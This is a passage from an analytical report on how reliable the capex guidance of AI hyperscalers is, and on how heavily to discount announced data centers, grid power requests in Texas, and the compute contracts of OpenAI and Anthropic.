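Only Meta's 2023 guidance was too high. In October 2022, Meta expected to spend $34–39 billion the next year and attributed substantially all of the growth to AI capacity. Its capex instead fell by 12%, from $32.04 billion in 2022 to $28.10 billion in 2023. Meta cut costs in 2023, recording $3.45 billion of restructuring charges, and changed the design of its data centers. In late 2023 it was preparing to "ramp up construction" on sites with the new design, according to TipRanks (2023), which reposted the company's release. Meta therefore probably delayed part of the spending it had planned for 2023.

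The two-year totals fit that explanation. The midpoints of Meta's guidance for 2023 and 2024 add up to $69 billion, and it spent $67.3 billion. But the near match may be a coincidence, because Meta gave its 2024 guidance in October 2023, when it already knew about most of the shortfall and could have included any postponed spending in the new range.

Correcting guidance with the latest ratio of actual to guided spending can also mislead. Multiplying the $32.5 billion midpoint of Meta's 2024 guidance by the 2023 ratio of 0.77 would have predicted $25 billion, but Meta spent $39.2 billion.

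For the four first-guidance figures, R averages 1.09, with a standard deviation of 0.21. This average is close to the Australian median of 1.08 for all spending at the start of the financial year. It is well below the median of 1.25 for equipment outside mining at the same point, but small firms' unplanned purchases inflate the equipment median.

The spread of the errors is a bigger problem than the bias. In a typical year from 1947 to 1957, 48% of large American manufacturers came within 20% of their annual investment plans. Of the four cases here, only Meta in 2025 did. These companies have been less predictable than an ordinary large manufacturer of the 1950s, probably because they were growing much faster.

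Four ratios are also too few to establish a bias. With a standard deviation of 0.21, the average of four independent ratios would have a standard error of about 0.11, so 1.09 is less than one standard error from 1. But these ratios aren't independent, because three come from the same company and the two for 2025 come from companies responding to the same surge in AI demand.

Meta also began giving its first guidance later. Until 2023 it gave a preliminary figure in October, about 14 months before the end of the year it covered. It then moved its first outlook to the fourth-quarter call, usually in late January, about 11 months before the end of the year. Ratios since then should be closer to 1 even if Meta's planning has not improved.

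### Guidance for 2026

All three companies have raised their 2026 guidance, and by almost the same percentage:

| Company | First guidance ($ billion) | Guidance in October 2026 | New midpoint / first midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 1.12 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 1.11 |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 1.10 |
| Total of midpoints | 505 | 560 | 1.11 |

Alphabet moved its guidance to $180–190 billion and then, in July, to $195–205 billion (S&P Global, 2026). Amazon raised its figure the same month (D'Innocenzio, 2026). In October, Amazon and Alphabet left their plans unchanged, and Meta raised only the low end of its range.

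Higher component prices could explain all three revisions of 10–12%, which makes them weaker evidence that guidance starts too low. Microsoft attributed about 13% of its own April figure to these prices. If the other companies faced a similar increase, they could have raised their plans this much without ordering more servers. Some may have paid less because they design their own chips or bought memory early.

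Because the errors have shared causes, they cancel out less when the companies' guidance is added together. If the three companies are about the same size and each one's guidance is typically wrong by 20%, independent errors would make the total typically wrong by about 12%. If the errors always moved together, the total would typically be wrong by the full 20%. The 2026 revisions are much closer to the second case.

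Alphabet spent $35.7 billion, $44.9 billion and $51.4 billion on capex in the first three quarters of 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). To reach its planned range for the year, it has to spend another $63–73 billion by the end of December. The bottom of the range requires a rise of 23% from the third quarter, and the midpoint requires 32%. Quarterly capex has grown by an average of 21% over the past four quarters, and never by more than 28%. Another rise of 21% would bring the year's total to about $194 billion, just under the range.

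Alphabet confirmed its forecast on October 28, four weeks into the quarter, so its managers presumably expect deliveries to jump. But a miss of a few billion dollars would be weak evidence of its intentions. Anat Ashkenazi, its chief financial officer, warned investors on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that the supply of components, their price and the timing of cash payments could change the reported figure. Alphabet counts spending when it pays cash, so a supplier's bill due in January would count towards 2027.

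### Guidance against simple extrapolation

Meta's record is long enough to compare its guidance with two naive benchmarks, one that assumes no change from the previous year and one that assumes the same growth as the previous year. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the 2026 result is the midpoint of Meta's October range.

| Year | Midpoint of first guidance | No change | Last year's growth repeated | Result |
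|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.5 | 32.0 | – | 28.1 |
| 2024 | 32.5 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 39.2 |
| 2025 | 62.5 | 39.2 | 54.8 | 72.2 |
| 2026 | 125 | 72.2 | 133 | 140 |

Guidance was closer to actual spending than either benchmark in 2024 and 2025. In 2023, assuming no change would have been much more accurate, and in 2026 repeating last year's growth looks likely to be the most accurate. The benchmarks have a slight advantage in the first two years because they use the full total for the year then ending, which a forecaster in October wouldn't yet have had.

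Guidance was most clearly useful for predicting the change in spending from 2023 to 2024. Meta's capex had fallen by 12% in 2023, and extrapolation implied another fall. Meta's guidance range implied a rise of about 16%. The actual rise was 40%, so the range was far too low, but it had the direction right. Meta's guidance for 2023 had wrongly implied an increase.

Meta, Alphabet and Amazon together spent about $292 billion in 2025. The five largest hyperscalers' capex grew by 69% that year, and repeating that growth for these three gives $493 billion for 2026. Their first guidance for 2026 added up to $505 billion, and the October figures add up to $560 billion, so guidance was barely better than extrapolation for the combined total.

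Guidance was more useful for telling the companies apart, such as judging which will add the most computing capacity, than for predicting the industry's total. A uniform 69% growth rate would have put Alphabet at $154 billion, compared with $180 billion in its February guidance and about $200 billion now. For Amazon, however, the uniform rate gave $216 billion, which was closer to the current plan than Amazon's own first figure.

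Multiplying the $505 billion in guidance by the average ratio of 1.09 would have improved the forecast, giving about $550 billion, within 2% of the October total. Much of this accuracy was luck. The average is as low as 1.09 only because it includes Meta's 2023 shortfall, and nothing similar has happened in 2026. A forecaster who reasonably argued that conditions were similar to 2025, and used only that year's ratios, would have predicted about $600 billion, 7% too high.

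### Why guidance may start low or high

Falling share prices give finance chiefs a motive for caution. When Alphabet announced its first 2026 spending range in February, its shares initially fell more than 6% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2026). In October they fell nearly 13% in a day, erasing more than $500 billion of market value (EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026)).

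However, the October fall is weak evidence of how investors react to higher guidance, because Alphabet hadn't changed its forecast. Investors were reacting to advertising revenue below analysts' estimates and to capex above the cash the business generated. A week earlier, Meta's shares rose as much as 7% after it raised the bottom of its guidance range. If investors don't consistently punish higher guidance, companies have less reason to hide their plans than the October fall suggests.

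Alphabet's first 2026 range also seems unlikely to have been deliberately low. It was about double the company's 2025 spending and shocked analysts. If Alphabet had wanted to start low and surprise investors gradually, it could have announced $140 billion in February and still exceeded every forecast.

Companies can also have reasons to state a high figure. A large capex plan reassures suppliers deciding whether to build another memory plant that their customers will keep buying, and it reassures customers choosing where to run their AI models for the next five years that the cloud provider will have capacity. It may also discourage smaller rivals from trying to keep up. These incentives don't show that Alphabet or Amazon exaggerates, and in 2025 and 2026 the figures were too low. But they are a reason not to assume that guidance is always a minimum.

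Supply shortages can make a company spend less than it planned, because it can't get all the equipment it wants, or more, because prices rise. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, expected the company to be short of computing capacity throughout 2026, and listed power, land and the supply chain among the constraints. In 2026 higher prices seem to have had the larger effect at most of these companies, but late deliveries lowered Microsoft's figure.

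Pichai also said that, because of supply chain delays, how far Alphabet could close the gap during 2026 depended on what it had done in earlier years. This implies that a company can add little capacity within the year. Much of an upward revision in July must then come from higher prices, faster deliveries of equipment already on order, or early payments for the following year.

According to Ashkenazi, Alphabet's managers estimate what each internal team and group of customers needs and what the investment would earn, then choose a total for the company and divide it up. They also consider cash flow and the balance sheet, and they review the decision during the year. The guidance is therefore closer to a budget than a forecast, and managers can raise it when they see more demand or cut it if cash becomes scarce.

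### Analysts' forecasts

Analysts' forecasts were much further off than the companies' guidance. Before Alphabet gave its first guidance for 2026, analysts expected it to spend $115–120 billion (Invezz, 2026). The midpoint of Alphabet's guidance was more than 50% higher. Alphabet now plans to spend $200 billion. The analysts' forecast was 41% below that figure, and the company's first guidance was 10% below it.

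Once a company has given guidance, analysts stay close to it. Just before Alphabet's July results, their average forecast was $187.8 billion, $2.8 billion above the midpoint of the company's $180–190 billion range. Alphabet then raised the midpoint by $15 billion to $200 billion, so analysts had anticipated less than a fifth of the increase.

The July results also show that one quarter's spending is a poor guide to the rest of the year. Alphabet's second-quarter capex was slightly below what analysts expected, yet the company raised its full-year guidance by 8%.

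The errors are larger for years that companies haven't yet covered with guidance. Barron's found in August 2026 that analysts had raised their estimates for 2027 by 183% on average, compared with a usual revision of 33%. So consensus forecasts for 2028 or 2030 deserve very little weight, even though charts of future AI spending often rely on them.

Analysts' recent forecasts were too low, but the next ones may not be. As Gennaioli and colleagues found for earnings, analysts tend to expect recent conditions to continue. This makes their forecasts too low when growth accelerates and too high when it slows. As of late 2026, analysts have just raised their 2027 forecasts after two years of surprises, so those forecasts are less likely to be far too low than forecasts were a year ago, and more likely to be too high if growth slows.

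The companies have so far indicated only the direction of their 2027 spending, not the amount. Alphabet has said that capex will increase further, and Ashkenazi promised more details with the fourth-quarter results. Amazon expects a significant increase, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, gives $300 billion as Alphabet's expected capex for 2027 but doesn't say who expects it, so forecasters shouldn't treat it as guidance.

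### What managers say on earnings calls

Most companies don't publish a range for their capital spending, so researchers have tried to extract investment plans from what managers say. In *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* (2024), Jha, Qian, Weber and Yang gave earnings call transcripts to a language model and asked it whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending. They turned the answers into a score for each company and quarter.

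The score predicted capital spending up to nine quarters ahead, even after the researchers controlled for Tobin's q, a common predictor of investment that divides a company's market value by the cost of replacing its assets. The score also correlated strongly with finance chiefs' survey answers, so it probably reflected real plans rather than general optimism.

This agrees with the Japanese evidence that investment plans contain information beyond expected sales and profits. It covers thousands of companies, far more than the hyperscalers' record can. But the score measures only the direction and rough strength of a change, so for the hyperscalers it has the same weakness as the balance of "up" and "down" survey answers.

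Jha and colleagues also found that companies with high scores had unusually low stock returns afterwards. Investors may have been too enthusiastic about expansion plans, or the companies may have invested too much. Either explanation is relevant now that some hyperscalers depend on investors to fund part of their spending.

### Paying for the plans

Until 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could mostly pay for their capex from their own businesses. The usual measure of this is free cash flow, the cash a company's operations generate minus its capex. Alphabet's was $73.3 billion for all of 2025, but −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and −$9.1 billion in the third.

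| | Period | Cash from operations ($ billion) | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | – | – | −2.1 |

Amazon's capex figure is the sum implied by the other two columns. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports that Amazon had free cash flow of $14.8 billion a year earlier. Since then, its operations have generated $37.6 billion more, but its spending on property and equipment has risen by $94.8 billion. Amazon's problem is therefore how fast it is investing, since the underlying business is doing well. Meta's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

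Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter probably makes its business look worse than it is. Changes in items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and inventory absorbed $17.4 billion of cash, and without them free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Some of these changes may reverse. But Alphabet put $11 billion into inventory in the first nine months of 2026, and it now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips. If most of the inventory consists of such systems, Alphabet is spending several billion dollars on AI hardware that will never appear in its capex.

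If Alphabet's operations again generate $42.3 billion in the fourth quarter and it spends the $63–73 billion that its plan requires, its free cash flow will be between −$21 billion and −$31 billion. Alphabet has been raising money for this spending. It announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway, and it issued $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. It also stopped buying back shares. The money announced in June would cover shortfalls of this size for about three quarters.

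Meta intends to create a class of non-voting stock, which would let it raise cash without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). It also has to pay an $18 billion settlement with nearly all US states, equal to about 13% of its planned capital spending for 2026.

A company with negative free cash flow can keep to its investment plans as long as others will lend to it or buy its shares. In 2023, Meta's managers could decide for themselves whether to cut capex, but a company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars every quarter also needs investors to agree, and they can change their minds from one set of results to the next.

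### How easily companies could cut

Servers are the easiest part of capex to cut. Microsoft has said it can slow its chip purchases if demand weakens. Servers account for around 60% of Alphabet's planned spending for 2026, or about $120 billion, so halving server purchases would cut its capex by about 30% without affecting the buildings under construction.

Contracts limit how quickly companies could cut their spending. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run past 2031. That is more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate, but the total doesn't show how much Alphabet would have to spend in 2027 if it wanted to stop.

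Meta's 2023 cut is the only large one in the record, and Meta made it without a recession or financial crisis. The company planned to increase capex by about 14% but reduced it by 12%. Its capex was then about a fifth of the current level. Because companies have to book scarce components so early, a larger share of spending is probably under contract now, which would make an equally fast cut harder.

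### Are the forecasts still too low?

Strong demand is one reason to expect spending to exceed guidance again. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon's cloud sales rose by 39%, the fastest growth in nearly five years. Jassy expects growth of about 40% in each of the next two years and told investors that customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. If these companies are short of capacity, they have reason to keep ordering, and the pattern in 2025 and 2026 suggests that their first figures for 2027 will also be too low.

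One weakness in the argument is that the evidence of demand comes largely from the companies that sell the capacity, and some of their biggest customers are AI developers that depend on investors' money. Even large, sincere orders from such customers can be vulnerable to a change in financial markets.

People who think the spending is fragile point first to the companies' cash. Fortune (2026) described a July selloff of large technology shares in which Microsoft's price fell to 19 times its expected profits, against a ten-year average of 27. Brad Warden, a portfolio manager at Nomura Asset Management, said the companies looked cheap but were "guilty until proven innocent". Alphabet's older businesses are also growing more slowly. Its search revenue rose 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Search revenue funds much of the AI investment, so a further slowdown would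 leave a larger gap for investors to fill.

Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst quoted by Gerut, takes a position between the two, arguing that Alphabet's difficulty was paying for the expansion rather than finding customers. This seems right for late 2026, but the plans could still be at risk, because a company that can't raise money has to cut its spending even if customers are waiting.

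Strong demand and signed orders make a sharp fall in spending within a few months unlikely, so guidance for the current quarter and the next is fairly reliable. A loss of investor confidence would mostly affect plans for a year or more ahead, for which companies have given no amounts and analysts' forecasts are least accurate.

The ratio of actual spending to the midpoint of first guidance has so far ranged from 0.77 to 1.22. If Alphabet's first guidance for 2027 has a midpoint of $300 billion, those ratios would put its spending between $231 billion and $366 billion. Even the low figure would be about 15% more than in 2026. But the lowest ratio comes from a year in which Meta paid for its own investment, and none of the four ratios comes from a year in which a hyperscaler needed outside money and couldn't get it.

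## Discounting announced data centers, power requests and compute contracts

By late 2026, the hyperscalers had said that their capex would rise in 2027, but not by how much. A forecaster who needs figures for 2028 or 2030 therefore has to use other stated plans: announced data centers, requests for electricity, and contracts for computing capacity. These plans extend years further ahead than capex guidance and add up to far larger sums, but many will not be carried out. The best guide to how heavily to discount a plan is how much the developer or buyer would lose by abandoning it.

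| Plan | Cost of walking away | Evidence on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Press announcement | Some credibility | Few totals that anyone can check |
| Request for a grid connection | Study fees, sometimes a deposit | 1% of the load requested in Texas was running in April 2026, though most of it wasn't due yet |
| Site with approved power | Land and deposits | 19% of the approved load in Texas was running |
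| Building under construction | Money already spent | One late site led CoreWeave to cut its 2025 capex guidance by 40% |
| Take-or-pay contract | The minimum payment | The buyer owes the money unless the supplier fails to deliver |

### Requests for power in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, or ERCOT, runs the grid for most of the state and publishes how much power large new sites have asked for. Most of these sites are data centers and cryptocurrency mines. ERCOT (2026) sorted the April 2026 requests by stage:

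| Stage | Gigawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

Developers have asked for more than five times the grid's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts (GW).

The 1.3% is not a realization ratio, because most of these sites aren't due yet and many of the requests are new. Load under study rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in the 11 months to October 2025, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*, and most of those projects aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028. It is fairer to compare the 5.9 GW with the 31.1 GW that had at least met ERCOT's requirements, which gives the 19% in the first table. Even the 19% is slightly too high, because ERCOT measures running load by adding up the highest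 demand each site has ever reached, and the sites peaked at different times.

### How ERCOT discounts the requests

A 2023 Texas law requires ERCOT to include in its forecast both load under contract and load for which utilities have only signed attestations, known as officer letters. Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) lists the two separately.

ERCOT thought the 2025 total was too high and published an adjusted version that counted data centers at about half of their requested load and delayed starting dates by 180 days. Kristi Hobbs, an ERCOT executive quoted by S&P Global, said ERCOT based the adjustments on how past officer letters and data centers had turned out.

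The delay adds a lot to the discount when requests are growing fast. If the total load due to be connected doubles every year, moving all the dates back by 180 days lowers the total for any given day by 29%. Halving what remains leaves 36% of the original figure.

A ratio of about one half can also mean either that half the requested load gets built or that finished sites draw half the power they requested. Some finished sites draw less than they requested because they are still filling up with servers, and others because they reserved more than they needed. If 60% of the requested load gets built and the finished sites draw half of what they requested, actual demand is 30% of the requested load. The distinction matters for AI forecasts because a half-full building, unlike a cancelled one, will probably hold more chips later.

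The 2026 forecast was even larger, with utilities' submissions implying peak demand of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. One utility, Oncor, expected its large new loads to grow from 5 GW in 2026 to 110 GW in 2032, according to Texas Scorecard, which also reported that ERCOT told regulators it had concerns about using the numbers. The concerns seem justified. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* lists 15.9 GW of new load with approved planning studies and another 51 GW under review that could connect by the end of 2028. Together these total about 67 GW, but demand would have to exceed the record by more than 190 GW to reach the 2029 forecast.

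ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered regulators two ways to correct the forecast. One was a historical realization rate, for which ERCOT would take the large computing sites it had asked about in 2025 and check how many of those due to receive power by March 1, 2026 had received it.

This sample is a weak basis for a long-range forecast. Sites due within about a year are usually the most advanced, so their success rate would overstate the chances of a site that a developer hopes to open in 2032. A site that opened in April 2026 would also count as a failure, although it was only a month late.

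ERCOT recommended its other option, counting the load that comes through a new sorting process called Batch Zero. The process sorts roughly 450 GW of requests by maturity and gives fully studied projects their full allocation. ERCOT's board adopted it on June 2, 2026, effective July 11.

Sorting projects should work better than a flat discount, which gives the same weight to a site with transformers on order as to one with only an application. But sorting takes longer. When ERCOT made the proposal in May, it didn't expect to finalize the adjusted forecast until mid-August.

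### One data center in several queues

A developer that wants one data center often doesn't know which utility can connect it first. Applying costs little compared with a delay, so the developer may apply to several utilities and build wherever it can get power soonest. Each utility counts the full load in its own forecast. Several developers may also be competing to house the same cloud company's servers, which adds more duplicate requests.

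If developers file an average of k power requests per project, and a share p of projects goes ahead, then p / k of the requests turn into data centers. With three requests per project and 60% of projects going ahead, that is 20%. A forecaster who adds up requests across states and discounts only for cancelled projects would predict three times as many data centers as get built.

A realization rate from past requests already accounts for some duplicates, but duplication probably rises when power becomes scarce, so a rate from 2023 could be far too high for requests made in 2026. Many of the Texas requests are duplicates, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes articles written by an AI model. The article gives no count, and a grid operator can't easily detect duplicates filed in another state.

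Utilities can discourage duplicates by making requests expensive. In 2025, AEP Ohio, which serves the area around Columbus, began requiring new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Once developers had to commit to paying, they dropped more than half of the load they had requested, and the utility's list fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. That reduction is close to ERCOT's discount, though the two figures measure different things. Texas has since passed a law, Senate Bill 6, with its own financial security and disclosure rules.

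### Late and cancelled sites

Many sites miss their dates even when those dates are only months away. In its *ERCOT 2026 Vulcan Summer Analysis*, the energy data company SynMax counted 4.7 GW of data-center and cryptocurrency load due to start in Texas by August 2026. Based on the lack of construction, it judged that 3.1 GW, or two-thirds, would probably be late. Cryptocurrency mining made up about half of the 4.7 GW and slightly more of the expected delays, so the late share for other data centers was probably a little lower. SynMax sells this kind of tracking, so it has some interest in showing that official dates are unreliable.

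The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that shortages of transformers and other electrical equipment would delay or cancel 30–50% of data centers due nationwide in 2026, The Machine Herald reported. The estimate doesn't separate delays from cancellations, which affect a forecast very differently.

Suppose 40% of each year's planned capacity opens a year late and developers cancel nothing. If planned additions are the same every year, developers still add as much as they planned, because last year's late sites make up for this year's. If planned additions double every year, last year's late sites equal only 20% of this year's plan, so developers add 80% of what they planned. They would add 60% if they cancelled the late projects instead. Delays therefore reduce spending less than the share of late projects suggests, as long as the late sites eventually open. Gas projects in the Australian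 mining boom followed a similar pattern.

### Local opposition

Opposition from residents has become another reason projects fail. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

A local vote usually binds one town or county, and a developer that loses may be able to build in the next one. Moving delays the project, but may barely change a hyperscaler's total capex. State action has a wider reach. Texas froze approvals for new data centers in 2026, and Stan (2026), in *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision*, reported that this could push the final investment decision on a gas-powered site Chevron is planning for Microsoft to 2027.

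The moratorium should matter much less for sites where building has started. In *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, Industrial Info Resources values the data centers under construction in Texas at nearly $90 billion and expects the moratorium to have little effect on them. Opposition in 2026 is therefore a better reason to lower forecasts for 2028 and later than to lower those for 2027.

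### Stargate

In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI data centers over four years. Eighteen months later, its organizers still had to prove that they could build infrastructure on that scale, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in the trade publication Data Center Knowledge.

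Outsiders can't calculate a realization ratio yet, because the four years run until January 2029 and the spending is spread over several companies' accounts. The Texas figures allow a rough check on progress. Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, is the largest project in the state's $89.5 billion of active construction. Even the full $89.5 billion would be only 18% of Stargate's $500 billion. But the construction figure may leave out some of the chips, which together with other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost.

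Stargate's largest site, Project Jupiter in New Mexico, is priced at $165 billion and has drawn protests and lawsuits, according to Darth Sahara (2026), a pseudonymous writer for the Russian technology site iXBT. Oracle has promised the state 2 GW of renewable energy to ease the tension, but the data center itself will still run on gas.

The Stargate site in New Mexico is planned to power 2.45 GW of computing with on-site fuel cells. In July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis warned that problems supplying them with gas could delay the project by one or two years, according to ServerNews. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, last updated in September, lists the site as under construction and projects that it will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in the last quarter of 2028. A forecaster who fully accepts SemiAnalysis's warning would move that capacity to 2029 or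 2030, unless Epoch AI's date already allows for some delay. Spending on the site has clearly begun, but the completion date is uncertain by about as long as it takes to design a new generation of chips.

### OpenAI's commitments

In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI cut its plans by more than half.

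If OpenAI had planned to spend the $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years, $875 billion would fall in the first five, so $600 billion would be a cut of about a third. But its spending was rising, and if it grew by 20% a year, only about $630 billion would fall in the first five years, making the cut about 5%. Without a yearly schedule, outsiders can't tell how much of the plan OpenAI dropped.

The $1.4 trillion also seems to have included agreements that were far from final. One of OpenAI's largest deals, for 10 GW of Nvidia systems, was a letter of intent, and Nvidia warned its shareholders in November 2025 that it might never become a contract.

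OpenAI has kept signing new deals since the lower figure appeared. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that OpenAI leased a 10-GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in August 2026. A few weeks earlier, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described talks in which Nvidia might guarantee a loan for a new campus. A lender that wants Nvidia's guarantee evidently doubts that OpenAI's promise to pay is enough. The guarantee would make the project more likely to go ahead, but Nvidia would carry some of OpenAI's risk.

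Forecasts that use OpenAI's own projections, such as Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of when AI agents will manage month-long tasks, inherit this uncertainty.

### CoreWeave's late site

CoreWeave, which rents out data centers full of AI chips, began the second half of 2025 expecting capex of $20–23 billion for the year. In November, with seven weeks of the year left, it cut the range to $12–14 billion because an outside developer was late finishing a data center. The new midpoint was 0.60 of the old one, lower than any ratio in Meta's and Alphabet's record.

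The customer agreed to a later schedule, and the contract kept its full value. CoreWeave then gave spending guidance of $30–35 billion for 2026. Its plans were therefore a poor predictor of which year it would spend the money, even though demand had not weakened. One late building has much less effect on the total spending of a hyperscaler with dozens of sites under way. Forecasts need a wider margin of error for small, fast-growing data-center companies than for Amazon or Alphabet.

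### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, on October 26, 2026. The filing shows how binding some compute contracts are. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments in an amendment filed a week later. The table compares these payments with an earlier agreement with SpaceX, reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

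| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 – July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 – April 2036 | Pays the difference if it spends less; can cancel only for a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 – June 2033 | Can cancel for a breach by Microsoft, or any block of capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
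| SpaceX (May 2026) | nearly 45 | to May 2029 | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice |

Herrera's earlier report gave May 2033 as the end of the Microsoft contract, and the amendment moved it to June.

The Microsoft and SpaceX deals have almost the same headline value, about $45 billion each. But Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month and can cancel with 90 days' notice, so it is never committed to more than about $3.75 billion. A forecaster who gave both headline values the same weight would overstate the SpaceX commitment about twelvefold. The SpaceX deal, signed in May, is one of a series that the two companies signed between May and October 2026, worth up to $120.5 billion in total through 2029.

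The Microsoft contract also grew between the announcement and the filing. Anthropic had committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft when the companies announced the contract in November 2025, according to NVIDIA. The minimum is now about 1.5 times that. Announced amounts can be too low when the buyer is short of capacity.

The contract commits Anthropic to a minimum amount of spending, but the chips may arrive later than it assumes. Some of the capacity Microsoft rents from other companies is already late. If Microsoft can't deliver a block of capacity, Anthropic may cancel it, and then neither the spending nor the computing will happen.

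Anthropic is also committing to buildings before it commits to most of the chips inside them. Its stated strategy, quoted by Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, is to secure data-center space early "while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). It usually arranges computing 12 to 18 months before it needs the capacity. A 15-year lease on a building is therefore a poor guide to how many chips it will hold in its third year, and chips and other equipment account for most of the cost.

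### Why the totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's commitments at anywhere from $475 billion to $900 billion, partly because the reports came out at different times. In September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carried a Reuters report of at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. The October filing included more deals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, put the total at more than $750 billion.

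*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds $417 billion of agreements to an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity in 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations. Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025. That date can't be right, because Global Data Center Hub's figures for that day put purchase commitments at $54.6 billion and leases that hadn't started at $50.2 billion. By June 30, 2026, the two totals had reached $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion. These categories overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't add them together.

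Not all contracted spending is binding. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70% by value of seven contracts worth a total of $630 billion, which left about $189 billion it could in principle cancel.

The most useful figures include due dates. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), a November 10 amendment puts Anthropic's total obligations at $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Only 8% of the total is therefore planned spending for the coming year.

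The rest of the amount due by 2030 averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year, so its existing contracts imply annual spending of roughly three times that rate.

### If the buyer cannot pay

Anthropic can cover the payments due in the 12 months after September. Sean counts $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit, about twice the amount due, excluding any money from selling shares.

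Anthropic's ability to make its payments in later years depends on revenue growth. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year. That annual figure would have to rise by more than 70% to equal the average payments from late 2027, before salaries and other costs. Such growth is plausible, since revenue rose 47% in one quarter. But most customers pay by usage, and many can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract that it had yet to earn.

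In December 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expected, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand fell short. Taken literally, that leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance that growth will be slower than the plan assumes. Anthropic has also signed most of its commitments since then.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are helping to finance its purchases from them. The chipmaker Broadcom may lend it up to $42 billion to cover rent on chips, at 9% interest that Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic added all the interest to the debt, $10 billion borrowed today would become $15.4 billion after five years. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue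 targets. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, it could lose income and financing together, which makes a shortfall harder to absorb than its cash balance suggests.

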